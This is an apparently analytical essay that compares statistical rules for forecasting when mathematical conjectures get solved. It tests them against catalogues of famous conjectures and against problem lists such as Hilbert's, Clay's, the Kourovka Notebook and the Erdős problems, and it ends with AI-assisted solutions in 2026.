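To estimate the true distribution of resolution times, Hisano and Sornette simulated catalogues in which the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year. They drew resolution times from four families of distributions and adjusted each to match the observed ages and the ratio of 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones. The differences in fit were not significant, and the parameters they report show that the data only weakly constrained the distribution.

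| Model | Median resolution time | Still open at 100 years | Still open at 200 years | Still open at 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 37% | 18% | 5% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 20% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| Burr type III | 15 years | 25% | 19% | 12% |

The inverse Gaussian's hazard rises at first and then settles near a constant. The Burr curve behaves like a power law at high ages, as Lindy reasoning predicts. Under the two curves, the shares of conjectures still open after 500 years differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Hisano and Sornette say the curves with exponential tails seemed to fit slightly better.

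The estimate of 1% a year depends heavily on how fast the number of conjectures posed each year is assumed to grow. Under a constant hazard, the ratio of solved to open conjectures equals the hazard rate divided by that growth rate. With 42 solved, 80 open and 2% growth, the hazard is 0.02 × 42/80, or 1.05% a year. The full list of 60 solved and 84 open would give 1.4%.

Counting the years that conjectures spent open gives a lower rate. Hisano and Sornette report that, after the cut, both curves fell by 2% a year, apart from the largest values. This implies that the 122 remaining conjectures stayed open for about 50 more years on average after their twentieth year, or 6,100 years in total. Mathematicians solved 42 of them, or about 0.7% per year spent open. With a hazard of 1%, the curves should have fallen by 3% a year, not 2%.

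In their first 20 years, the 144 conjectures spent a combined 2,660 years or so open, and mathematicians solved 18 of them, again about 0.7% a year. So the hazard in this catalogue looks about the same before and after 20 years. The v = 1 curve predicts about 0.8% before and 0.6% after, a difference too small to detect with so few solutions.

A few very old problems most obviously don't fit. Hisano and Sornette say that about half a dozen solved conjectures depart substantially from their model. Lipton and Regan's *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) mentions the honeycomb conjecture, the claim that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary. It was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, a conjecture would have less than a two-in-a-billion chance of staying open that long.

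This rules out the hypothesis that every conjecture has a hazard of 1% per calendar year, but the hazard per unit of effort could still be constant. If the number of people working on geometry had grown by 1% a year since 36 BCE, all their work up to 1999 would amount to less than 100 years of work at the 1999 level. With a hazard of 1% per year of work at that level, a conjecture would have at least a 37% chance of staying open until 1999. An extremely old problem may have received little attention for most of the time it was open.

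### A survival curve with a half-life of 117 years

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Its Kaplan-Meier estimate includes the conjectures that are still open. A rise in the number of conjectures posed over time does not by itself distort the estimate, because the method compares the solutions at each age only with the conjectures that reached that age unsolved.

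Its hazard is 0.59% a year, or about 1/170, a figure forecasters have also used for AGI. This is well below Hisano and Sornette's 1% but fairly close to the 0.7% obtained by counting years in their catalogue. Both lists come from Wikipedia and probably share many conjectures, so the agreement is mostly a check on the method.

AI Impacts describes the fit as close, but the fitting procedure was crude. It used a spreadsheet function that fits a straight line to the logarithms of the estimated shares and weights every point equally, whether the point is based on a hundred conjectures or three. The points are also not independent, because each share is the previous one multiplied by a new fraction, which makes a survival curve look smoother than the underlying data.

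The last point, at 750 years, had to be left out because its share was zero, and zero has no logarithm. AI Impacts says the point seems to fit the exponential reasonably well. The exponential predicts that 1.2% of conjectures would still be open at that age, and the v = 1 curve with the same median predicts 13%. But a Kaplan-Meier curve always drops to zero when the longest record in the list belongs to a solved problem, regardless of how many problems would have stayed open. The zero is therefore very weak evidence for the exponential.

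### How fame bends the curve

AI Impacts warns that remembered conjectures may differ from conjectures in general. The most important bias for Lindy reasoning is that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. The list would then omit forgotten conjectures that are still open, which would make the estimated hazard too high, especially for old conjectures.

Suppose the true hazard is 1% a year at every age, the number of conjectures posed each year grows by 2%, and the list leaves out half of the open conjectures more than a century old. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the hazard would then start near 1.0% a year, reach 1.1% at age 50 and rise to 1.5% from age 100. If the true hazard fell with age instead, this bias could hide much of the fall, and a careless reader of the list would find an apparently constant hazard.

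Recent solutions may also be easier to remember than earlier ones. This would add solved cases without adding matching open ones, which raises the estimated hazard whatever the history of posing. AI Impacts therefore seems to understate the problem when it says that this bias matters only because the rate of posing has probably changed. Recent solutions also include some of the longest waits, because a conjecture posed in 1850 could have been open for at most 50 years by 1900. The bias therefore steepens the curve, particularly at high ages.

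Conjectures can also become famous because attempts to solve them keep failing. A conjecture that someone proves within three years may never get a name or a Wikipedia page. If the list leaves out half of the conjectures solved within 20 years, a constant annual hazard of 1% will look like about 0.5% during those years and 1% afterward. The curve then starts too flat, and the hazard seems to rise with age.

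A list of conjectures that became famous for resisting solution has a low average hazard, so 117 years is probably too long a half-life for conjectures in general. It may be about right for an open problem that is already famous, if it became famous in the same way as the others on the list. Selecting only hard problems also reduces the variation in difficulty that would make a broader list's hazard fall over time.

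Missing young conjectures bias the estimate in the opposite direction, as Hisano and Sornette's counts showed. If recent conjectures get onto the list mainly by being solved, the early hazard will look too high and the curve will fall too fast at first. But Kaplan-Meier is much less sensitive to this than the ratio of solved to open conjectures. Adding the 39 or so young open conjectures that Hisano and Sornette's list seems to lack would add only about 350 years of waiting and lower the early hazard from 0.7% to 0.6%.

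Having few old cases can distort the tail of the curve in either direction. AI Impacts notes that the last hundred years of its curve contain few data points, so adding or removing one long-lived conjecture could make the tail look like a power law or an exponential.

On balance, the biases from fame probably favor constant hazard over Lindy reasoning. Catalogues leave out old conjectures that were forgotten, which makes the late hazard look too high, and conjectures that were solved quickly, which makes the early hazard look too low. A true hazard that fell moderately with age could easily look constant as a result. Following a fixed list of open conjectures would remove the bias toward solved ones, because the compiler would choose the problems before anyone knew which would be solved.

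### Forecasts for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette ended their study with a forecast of their own, a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They say that they combined the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians. But 41% is exactly what a constant hazard gives with no growth at all, over the whole 53 years from 1971:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − exp(−0.53) = 41%.

If the hazard had been 1% in 1971 and had grown with the world's population at 1.8% a year, the result would have been 59%.

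More importantly, 41 of the 53 years had already passed without a solution. Under constant hazard those years have no effect on the future, so the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was

1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) = 11%.

Their figure was therefore almost four times too high under their own model. They took the result as a sign that Arbesman and Courtland's 50% was the right order of magnitude, but both forecasts seem to contain the same mistake.

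P versus NP is still open. Fortnow treated it as unsolved in December 2026, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still lists it as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* In late 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its AI model Claude of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the paper does not claim to settle P versus NP, and no human mathematician had checked the proof.

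The failure to solve the problem by 2024 is only slight evidence against the published forecasts. The chance of the problem remaining unsolved was 59% under the published figure of 41% and 89% under the corrected figure of 11%, so the outcome favors the corrected figure by a factor of 1.5.

The table applies the main rules to P versus NP, counting from 1971. The second column gives each rule's forecast from the start of 2012, and the others give forecasts from 2026, when the problem was 55 years old.

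| Rule | Chance of a solution by 2024, if open in 2012 | Chance in the ten years from 2026 | Median further wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, 1% a year | 11% | 10% | 69 years |
| Constant hazard, half-life 117 years | 7% | 6% | 117 years |
| v = 1, median 117 years | 7% | 5% | 172 years |
| Gott's rule | 23% | 15% | 55 years |
| Lindy reasoning, mean version | 40% | 28% | 23 years |

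The two pure forms of Lindy reasoning give P versus NP the highest chances of an early solution because they are based only on its age, 55 years, which is short compared with the half-life of the famous conjectures. The v = 1 curve also accounts for that half-life, and it gives a chance of a solution in the next decade close to that from a constant hazard with the same half-life.

Lipton and Regan applied Gott's rule to the P versus NP problem in 2019. They dated it from 1956, when Kurt Gödel described the question in a letter to John von Neumann, and got even odds of a solution between 2040 and 2208. They also show that the prediction depends heavily on when the person applying the rule first heard of the problem. Regan heard of it in 1979, eight years after Cook published it, and the rule would have made him 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within weeks or months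 of publication, so for him the rule failed at a confidence level of 99.9%. They acknowledge that Lipton's early encounter with the problem was far from random.

Lipton and Regan also argue that constant hazard and Gott's rule begin to conflict when a conjecture is 87 years old. At that age, Gott's rule gives a 75% chance that it will stay open at least 29 more years, and a 1% annual hazard gives slightly less. The age depends on their choice of the 75% level. The two rules agree at 69 years for the 50% level and at 46 years for the 25% level. Lipton and Regan then move the conflict to age 43 because they read the 2% line in Hisano and Sornette's graph as a faster solving rate. In the preprint, that line is the upper limit set by growth in the number of conjectures posed.

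Experts' forecasts have not been obviously better than these simple rules. Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* recounts that in 1975 Michael Sipser, then a graduate student, bet Leonard Adleman an ounce of pure gold that someone would solve P versus NP by the end of the century. A 1% annual hazard gives a 22% chance of that. Gasarch (2002) asked theorists when they expected a solution, and 79 of the 100 people who replied gave a direct answer. Seventeen of those 79, or 22%, named a date before 2020. The same hazard gives a 16% chance of a solution in that period, though a share of best guesses is not a probability.

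Fortnow now expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because a proof that P and NP differ must rule out every possible efficient algorithm and he sees no good approach to doing that. This reason has little to do with the problem's age. If he is right, the most useful fact about the problem is that very little of the work toward a proof has been done, and a catalogue of waiting times doesn't record it.

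## Problem lists fixed in advance

A list written while all its problems were still open avoids the bias toward solved problems that affects the Wikipedia catalogues. When the Clay Mathematics Institute named its seven prize problems in 2000, nobody knew which ones mathematicians would solve, and an unsolved problem stays on the list even if people forget about it.

Some selection remains, because only open problems could go on the list. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and if someone had proved it in 1870, it could not have become a Clay problem. Its first 141 years are therefore no evidence of how fast mathematicians solve such problems. Statisticians correct for this by entering each problem into the calculation at its age on the day of listing. By 2000 the Clay problems had been open for a combined 463 years, and they have been open for another 159 since. One accepted solution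 in 159 years gives a hazard rate of 0.63% a year. Dividing by all 622 years would give 0.16%, which is much too low.

This correction does not help if the list-maker chose problems that were harder than others of the same age. The Clay problems were already famous when the institute chose them, and many mathematicians had tried to solve them. Listing a problem can also lead more people to work on it, especially if there is a million-dollar prize.

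Lists can also become famous because people made progress on their problems. In 1984 Douglas Ravenel ended a paper on topology with seven conjectures. Other mathematicians proved the first within four years and eventually proved all but one. People might not remember the list if no one had made progress on it.

### Hilbert's 23 problems and Smale's 18

The best-known list is David Hilbert's, from 1900. More than a century of results is available, but mathematicians still disagree about which of its problems are solved.

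| Status in late 2026 | Problems, with dates of solution or claimed solution |
|---|---|
| Accepted as solved | 3rd (1900), 17th (1927), 7th (1934), 11th (1924–37), 19th (1957), 14th (1958), 10th (1970), 21st (1908 or 1989), 18th (last part 1998) |
| Disputed, or solved only in part | 2nd (1931–36), 5th (1953), 13th (1957), 1st (1940–63), 15th (1987–2020), 6th (first part 1933, second part claimed 2025) |
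| Open, at least in part | 8th, 9th, 12th, 16th, 20th, 22nd |
| Too vague to settle | 4th, 23rd |

The first problem asks whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that such a set exists. Mathematicians disagree on whether this counts as a solution. The 21st problem has two possible solution dates because it can be read in two ways. Josip Plemelj proved one version in 1908, and Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample to a stricter version in 1989. The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis and other questions about prime numbers that are still open.

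These disputes affect whether the hazard appears to fall with age. The table below leaves out the two vague problems and splits the record into two 63-year periods. The strict count includes only accepted solutions, while the generous count adds all six disputed or partly solved problems, using the latest date for each.

| Count | Solved by 1963 | Solved 1963–2026 | Hazard rate to 1963 | Hazard rate after 1963 |
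|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 of 21 | 3 of 15 | 0.52% | 0.36% |
| Generous | 10 of 21 | 5 of 11 | 0.90% | 0.88% |

The strict count seems to mildly support Lindy reasoning, while the generous count looks like a constant hazard. With so few solutions, chance could easily produce the fall in the strict count's rate. Over the whole period, the rate is 0.45% a year by the strict count and 0.89% by the generous one. The 0.59% that AI Impacts found for famous conjectures lies between them.

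In the generous count, the hazard per year stayed level, but the hazard per unit of effort may still have fallen. If effort on Hilbert's problems grew by 1.8% a year, the figure Hisano and Sornette use for world population, then about three times as much effort went into them in the second period as in the first. A given amount of effort would then have produced only a third as many solutions per open problem.

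Steve Smale published a list of 18 problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold had asked several mathematicians for problems for the next century. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved three of them in full:

- the 14th, on the Lorenz attractor, a model of chaotic motion, in 2002
- the second, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2003
- the 17th, on solving polynomial equations quickly, in stages between 2008 and 2016

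They had also solved half of the 11th, and economists had proposed answers to the eighth, on market prices, without settling it. The 18th, on the limits of intelligence, is too vague to have a clear solution.

Excluding the 18th problem, a constant hazard of 1/170 to 1/100 a year predicts 2.5 to 4.0 solutions in those 27 years, which agrees well with the three observed. For the 14 problems still open, the same rates predict about 0.1 solutions in the following year, but in 2026 complete or partial solutions to four of them were claimed, all produced with the help of AI.

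Hilbert's, Smale's and Clay's lists are not independent tests. The Riemann hypothesis is on all three, and Smale's list shares four problems with Clay's, including the Poincaré conjecture. Adding up the results would count that conjecture twice.

### The seven Clay problems

The table gives each Clay problem's age in 2000 and its chance of being solved by 2026 under Gott's rule, which is 26/(age + 26). Some starting dates are judgment calls. The table dates Navier–Stokes, the problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, from Jean Leray's 1934 work on those equations. It dates Yang–Mills, a problem from particle physics, from the underlying theory of 1954.

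| Problem | Posed | Age in 2000 | Chance of a solution by 2026, Gott's rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 141 | 16% | Machine-checked proof, not accepted by Clay |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 96 | 21% | Solved |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | 66 | 28% | Solution claimed |
| Hodge conjecture | 1950 | 50 | 34% | Open |
| Yang–Mills | 1954 | 46 | 36% | Open |
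| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1965 | 35 | 43% | Open |
| P versus NP | 1971 | 29 | 47% | Open |

Adding the chances gives 2.3 expected solutions. Dating Navier–Stokes from the 1840s or Yang–Mills from the 1970s would change the total by only about 0.14. Constant hazard at 1/170 a year predicts

7 × (1 − exp(−26/170)) = 1.0 solutions,

and 1/100 a year predicts 1.6.

The institute has accepted one solution. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he declined it.

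The status of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, is less clear. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that can verify each step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of theorems, certified the proof as correct the next day.

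*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the Clay website still marked the problem "Unsolved" on 22 November. Under the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize for this proof, and quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

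The number of solved Clay problems could therefore be one, two or three, depending on whether we count the Riemann proof and the Navier–Stokes claim. The next table gives the chance of each total under five rules.

| Rule | Expected solutions | Exactly one | Exactly two | Exactly three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, 1/170 a year | 1.0 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Constant hazard, 1/100 a year | 1.6 | 34% | 30% | 15% |
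| v = 1, median 117 years | 0.9 | 39% | 17% | 4% |
| Gott's rule | 2.3 | 22% | 32% | 25% |
| Lindy reasoning, mean version | 3.7 | 3% | 13% | 26% |

With one solution, a constant hazard of 1/170 does better than Gott's rule by a factor of 1.8, but with three, Gott's rule does better by a factor of nearly five. The mean version of Lindy reasoning looks poor with one solution and does best of all with three. The ranking therefore depends on two results from the autumn of 2026, both produced with AI.

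It also matters which problems were solved. The Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes are the three oldest on the list, and Lindy reasoning gives the oldest problems the lowest chances of being solved. If exactly three of the seven are solved and age makes no difference, the chance that they are the three oldest is 1 in 35. Under Gott's rule, it is about 1 in 210. With this included, three solutions favor constant hazard at 1/170 over Gott's rule by a factor of only 1.3.

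The delay in acceptance makes the official count even less informative. The Poincaré proof took about seven years to win the prize. If that delay is typical, the official count covers only problems solved by about 2019, and a constant hazard rate predicts 0.7 to 1.2 solutions by then.

If the true hazard is 1/170 a year, it would typically take about 29 problems with ages like these to get 20-to-1 evidence against Gott's rule in 26 years. It would take about a thousand to get the same evidence against the v = 1 curve, because that curve's predictions are nearly the same as the true hazard's over this range of ages and years.

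### The Kourovka Notebook

Specialists keep much longer lists. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, edited by Khukhro and Mazurov (2014), collects problems in the abstract study of symmetry. The collection began at a 1965 meeting in Kourovka, and a new issue has appeared every two to four years, adding problems and recording solutions to old ones. More than 500 people have contributed to the collection, and the 21st issue, from 2026, adds 150 problems.

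The editors say that mathematicians have solved more than three-quarters of the problems in the first two issues. The 2026 issue supports this, and a similar share of the problems in the third issue has been solved. The table counts a problem as open if any part of it is open. The hazard is the constant rate of solving problems that would leave the observed share open.

| Issue | Problems, at least | Open in 2026 | Share open | Hazard rate, if constant |
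|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1965) | 87 | 20 | 23% | 2.4% |
| Second (1967) | 84 | 19 | 23% | 2.5% |
| Third (1969) | 60 | 15 | 25% | 2.4% |

These rates are about four times the 0.59% for famous conjectures and imply a half-life of about 29 years. Working mathematicians proposed most of these problems without waiting for them to become famous, which likely explains the higher rates. Forecasts based on the Clay list would probably overestimate how long an ordinary research question will stay open.

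The rates are approximate because the number of problems in each issue is a minimum, based on the highest problem number still printed in the main text, and the solved share includes a few problems that the editors removed as badly posed or no longer of interest. Some problems are labelled "well-known", so they were already open before 1965. The editors treat a problem as unsolved if its only solution is an AI proposal that no mathematician has confirmed.

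About half of the 20 remaining problems from 1965 require a description, a classification or a set of conditions. One example is "Describe the universal theory of free groups." A task like this may have no clear endpoint, whereas a single counterexample can settle a yes-or-no question. If open-ended tasks make up a growing share of the remaining problems, the list's hazard will fall with age. That fall would be an effect of mixed difficulty, but some of the difficulty comes from how the problems are worded.

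One share per issue does not show whether the hazard was constant, because many curves pass through the same point. Earlier issues could show this. With a constant hazard of 2.4%, 60% of the 1965 problems would still have been open in 1986, when the tenth issue appeared. With the v = 1 curve that leaves the same 23% open in 2026, only 46% would have been. Across all 231 problems from the first three issues, the gap would be about 14 percentage points, roughly four times the expected sampling error.

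The test is feasible because these problems are old relative to how long they typically take to solve. But in the early 1980s, group theorists announced the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. That result settled some of the Notebook's problems and made others irrelevant, so a burst of solutions just before 1986 could be mistaken for a high early hazard. Comparing the 1965 problems with later batches at the same age would help separate the effect of age from the effect of the classification.

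### Following the Wikipedia catalogues forward

The catalogues of famous conjectures can also serve as lists fixed in advance if we follow the conjectures that were open on a given date. Hisano and Sornette counted 84 open conjectures in January 2012. Over the next 14 years, constant hazard predicts

84 × (1 − exp(−14/170)) = 6.6 solutions at 1/170 a year,

and 11.0 at 1/100. Stopping at the start of 2026 excludes the burst of AI results later that year.

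A Lindy prediction depends on the ages of the 84 conjectures. If the ages follow the curve that Hisano and Sornette report, Gott's rule predicts nearly 20 solutions, more than two-thirds of them among the younger half of the conjectures. The v = 1 curve with a median of 117 years predicts about 6. A count near 9 would be evidence against Gott's rule but would not distinguish the v = 1 curve from constant hazard.

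Hisano and Sornette do not name the 84 conjectures, so this count cannot be made from the published data. Wikipedia's current list of proved conjectures has nine with proof dates from 2012 to 2025, including the Willmore conjecture in 2012 and the sensitivity conjecture in 2019. Nine is within the range that constant hazard predicts, but it cannot replace the missing count because editors may have added some of these conjectures only after someone proved them. The list also has no proofs from 2020 to 2025, which suggests that it is out of date, and most entries in the separate list of disproved conjectures have no dates.

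The count of solutions could also change by several depending on how a researcher classifies partial solutions. Wikipedia now has a separate table for 15 conjectures that mathematicians have settled in some cases but not others, such as the Kakeya conjecture, which they have proved in three dimensions but not in four or more.

AI Impacts came closer to a forward test when it updated its 2014 list in 2020. But it published a survival curve for the whole history of the conjectures and did not report how many were open in 2014 or how many of those had been solved by 2020. Constant hazard predicts only three to six solutions in six years for every 100 open conjectures, so even an exact count would be weak evidence.

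It is also unclear whether the younger conjectures were solved faster. Answering that requires the posing date of every conjecture open at the start, including those still open. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the posing and proof dates of conjectures proved since 1960, such as 1963 and 1971 for the Adams conjecture and 1890 and 1968 for the Heawood conjecture. Its table leaves out open conjectures, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of each age group was solved.

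A researcher could fill this gap using Wikipedia's edit history, which preserves the list as it stood in January 2012. The researcher would first record every conjecture that was open then and the date it was posed, then set rules for partial solutions and disputed proofs before looking up what happened. Independent readers could then check the literature for each conjecture's status at the end of 2025, and the researcher could compare the number of solutions in each age group with the years its conjectures spent open.

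Even this study would probably not settle the main question. If the 84 conjectures are split into a younger and an older half, a constant hazard of 1/170 predicts about 3.3 solutions in each half, while the v = 1 curve predicts about 3.5 in the younger half and 2.5 in the older. Distinguishing the two models over 14 years would require a few thousand conjectures, far more than Wikipedia lists. The old issues of the Kourovka Notebook are a more promising source, because they already cover six decades and mathematicians have solved most of the early problems.

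## Sudden changes in the means of solving: computers and AI

A new tool can change the chance of solving a problem, however old the problem is. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that they are, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations, far too many to check by hand. In 1952, when the problem was 100 years old, Gott's rule would have given a 19% chance of a solution by 1976, and a constant hazard with a half-life of 117 years would have given 13%, with no adjustment for the computer in either forecast.

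One problem cannot show how much a tool matters, but a tool that affects many problems at once provides a natural experiment. Suppose that a problem of age t has a hazard of k·h(t), where h(t) is the hazard before the tool arrived and k is the factor by which the tool multiplies it. Over a short period of w years,

solutions at age t = k · w · h(t) · (problems open at age t).

Because the factor k is the same at every age, dividing the number of problems solved at each age by the number open at that age gives the shape of h(t). Under constant hazard, the solved problems have the same mix of ages as the open ones. On the v = 1 curve with a median of 117 years, 20-year-old problems are solved at 1.6 times the rate of 100-year-old ones, however powerful the tool is.

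A burst of solutions also makes up for the shortage of data. If k is 10, one year yields about as many solutions as ten ordinary years. But the method gives the wrong shape if the tool helps old and young problems by different factors, for instance because the tool works best on questions nobody has tried to answer.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, mostly about whole numbers and networks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten (Quanta Magazine, 2026). His website became a popular testing ground for AI systems.

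Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the resolved share of the database rose from 35.5% in September 2025 to 47.2% on 17 October 2026. The table breaks down the change. The starting number of resolved problems and the number of new unresolved entries can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 352 | 640 |
| Existing entries newly marked resolved | +177 | −177 |
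| Entries changed back to unresolved | −6 | +6 |
| New entries | +54 | +176 |
| Entries removed | −1 | 0 |
| 17 October 2026 | 576 | 645 |

The rise in the resolved share is a poor measure of solving because Bloom and his contributors kept adding problems. Of the new entries, 54 were already resolved, so they are not evidence of recent solving. Another 176 were unresolved, which offset much of the effect of new solutions on the share and left the number of unresolved problems slightly higher than at the start. If all 177 newly resolved problems were on the original list, the resolved share of that list rose to about 53%.

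Willems takes these totals from the data file that Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao maintain, and other counts agree with them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives 1,217 problems at the start of September, 652 of them unsolved. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a large collection of open problems, lists 633 Erdős problems as open on 10 October.

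Counts differ slightly because people define "open" differently. Willems's 645 include 12 problems for which the standard axioms cannot prove the claim, cannot disprove it, or can do neither. Bloom's website colors such problems as solved, though mathematicians also disagree about whether Hilbert's first problem counts as solved. Under Huschenbeth's (2026) narrower definition, the number of open problems fell from 685 on 2 February to 625 in October.

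### Why the raw rate is an upper bound

Many of the 177 solutions were not new. Counting all of them would give a hazard rate of about 25% a year, based on an average of roughly 660 open problems over 13 months. This is about ten times the rate for the early Kourovka problems and forty times the rate for AI Impacts' famous conjectures.

In October 2025, a manager at the AI company OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Willems counts 28 problems newly marked resolved in October and only three in November.

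Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October, mostly by searching the literature. Tao described problem 728 as the first that AI had solved more or less autonomously without anyone finding the same result in earlier work. In most previous cases where a model wrote its own proof, somebody later found a solution in the literature.

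An overlooked solution distorts the record in two ways. Suppose Erdős posed a question in 1960, a paper answered it in 1981, and an AI model found the paper in 2025. The problem took 21 years to solve, but dating the solution to 2025 would make it 65. The problem also shouldn't be counted among those at risk of being solved in 2025, because it had already been solved.

Other corrections reduce the number of new AI solutions. Human mathematicians solved some of the problems, and Willems's data do not show which model, if any, helped. At the hazard rates measured for famous conjectures and for the Kourovka problems, mathematicians would have solved between 4 and 17 problems in those 13 months without any new tool. Some solutions may contain errors or answer a question that Erdős did not intend, and the maintainers reversed six of their decisions.

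The 25% is therefore an upper bound on the rate of new solutions recorded in the database. The rate of solutions announced by then could be higher, because the maintainers update the database with a delay. Willems shows no changes in the first half of October, although OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October.

Even so, the rate probably rose sharply. If three-quarters of the 177 were old solutions, the other 44 would give about 6% a year, ten times the rate for famous conjectures. If a typical Erdős problem was 50 years old, Gott's rule would predict about 14 solutions in the period, and the v = 1 curve with a median of 117 years would predict about 4, as would a constant hazard with the same median. No rule based on age could have predicted that the jump would come in 2025 and 2026 rather than a decade earlier or later.

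### The ages of problems in AI-assisted papers

Willems's figures do not include the dates when Erdős posed his problems. The broadest evidence on the ages of open problems comes from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), which examined all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted on the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Of these, 1,712 disclosed a substantive contribution from AI, such as help in constructing a proof. These 1,712 preprints yielded 717 records of named open problems.

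An AI model read the preprints and labelled 510 of the records as fully resolved (329 by proof and 181 by disproof), 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open, and 11 as unclear. The model relied on the authors' own descriptions and did not check the mathematics.

Estimates of the share of preprints with a substantive AI contribution depend on what counts as substantive. Jin and colleagues put the share at 14% in August. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that 6% of preprints credit AI with a substantial contribution, but both sources find that about a quarter acknowledged some use of AI.

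The year of posing is available for 329 of the 717 records. (The number of records labelled as proved is also 329, but this is a coincidence.)

| Year of posing | Records |
|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 68 |
| 1990–1999 | 24 |
| 2000–2025 | 201 |
| 2026 | 36 |
| Unknown | 388 |

Only 28% of the dated records are from before 2000. A constant hazard would also produce this if most open problems are recent, which they may be, so the figure does not by itself support Lindy reasoning. Estimating a hazard rate would require knowing how many open problems of each age mathematicians or AI systems could have worked on, and nobody knows this.

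The next table shows how much this matters by comparing three invented totals for the problems at risk. For illustration, it counts all 329 dated records as real solutions, 92 to problems from before 2000 and 237 to later ones.

| At risk, posed before 2000 | At risk, posed since 2000 | Solved, older problems | Solved, younger problems | Apparent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,000 | 18% | 8% | Rises with age |
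| 1,000 | 2,600 | 9% | 9% | Constant |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 12% | Falls with age |

The same solutions could therefore support any of the three views. The dated records also include problems that the authors only partly solved or left open.

Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest dated problems labelled as resolved. These problems date from 1913 to 1989, and about half had been open for 48 years or more. So at least 50 of the 68 records from before 1990 (74%) are labelled as resolved, close to the 71% for all records. This similarity does not show that AI solves old problems as easily as new ones, because authors are much more likely to write a paper about a problem if they have made progress on it.

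Some of the ages are also misleading. The oldest entry, the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, dates from 1913, but Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the 2026 paper presumably gives a new or machine-checked proof. Some of the 36 problems from 2026 may first appear in the papers that solve them. Such problems were never really open, and counting them would greatly inflate the hazard of young problems.

### What a dated corpus could add

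OpenFrontiers partly supplies the missing totals. Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 records from 62 sources, including workshop lists, prize lists and the Erdős database. For 3,389 of these records, they give the year the problem was posed, which ranges from 1611 to 2026.

These dates allow a rough comparison with the AI-assisted papers. The dated records include 260 problems from the 1970s, 869 from the 2010s and 878 from the 2020s so far. If the number rose every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s, 26% to 41% of the dated records are from before 2000. The share in the AI-assisted preprints is 28%, which suggests that a problem from before 2000 was between 0.6 and 1.1 times as likely to appear in them as a later one. Both constant hazard and the v = 1 curve fit within that range.

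Even this comparison assumes that the two sets of problems are alike, and the corpus has several gaps:

- Only 28% of its records have a year of posing.
- Yao and colleagues classify the status of 46% of the records as "unassessed", and they did not check whether those listed as open really are.
- The same problem can appear several times, because they did not remove duplicates.
- Only 41 records are marked as solved, so the corpus cannot show how fast people solved problems in the past.

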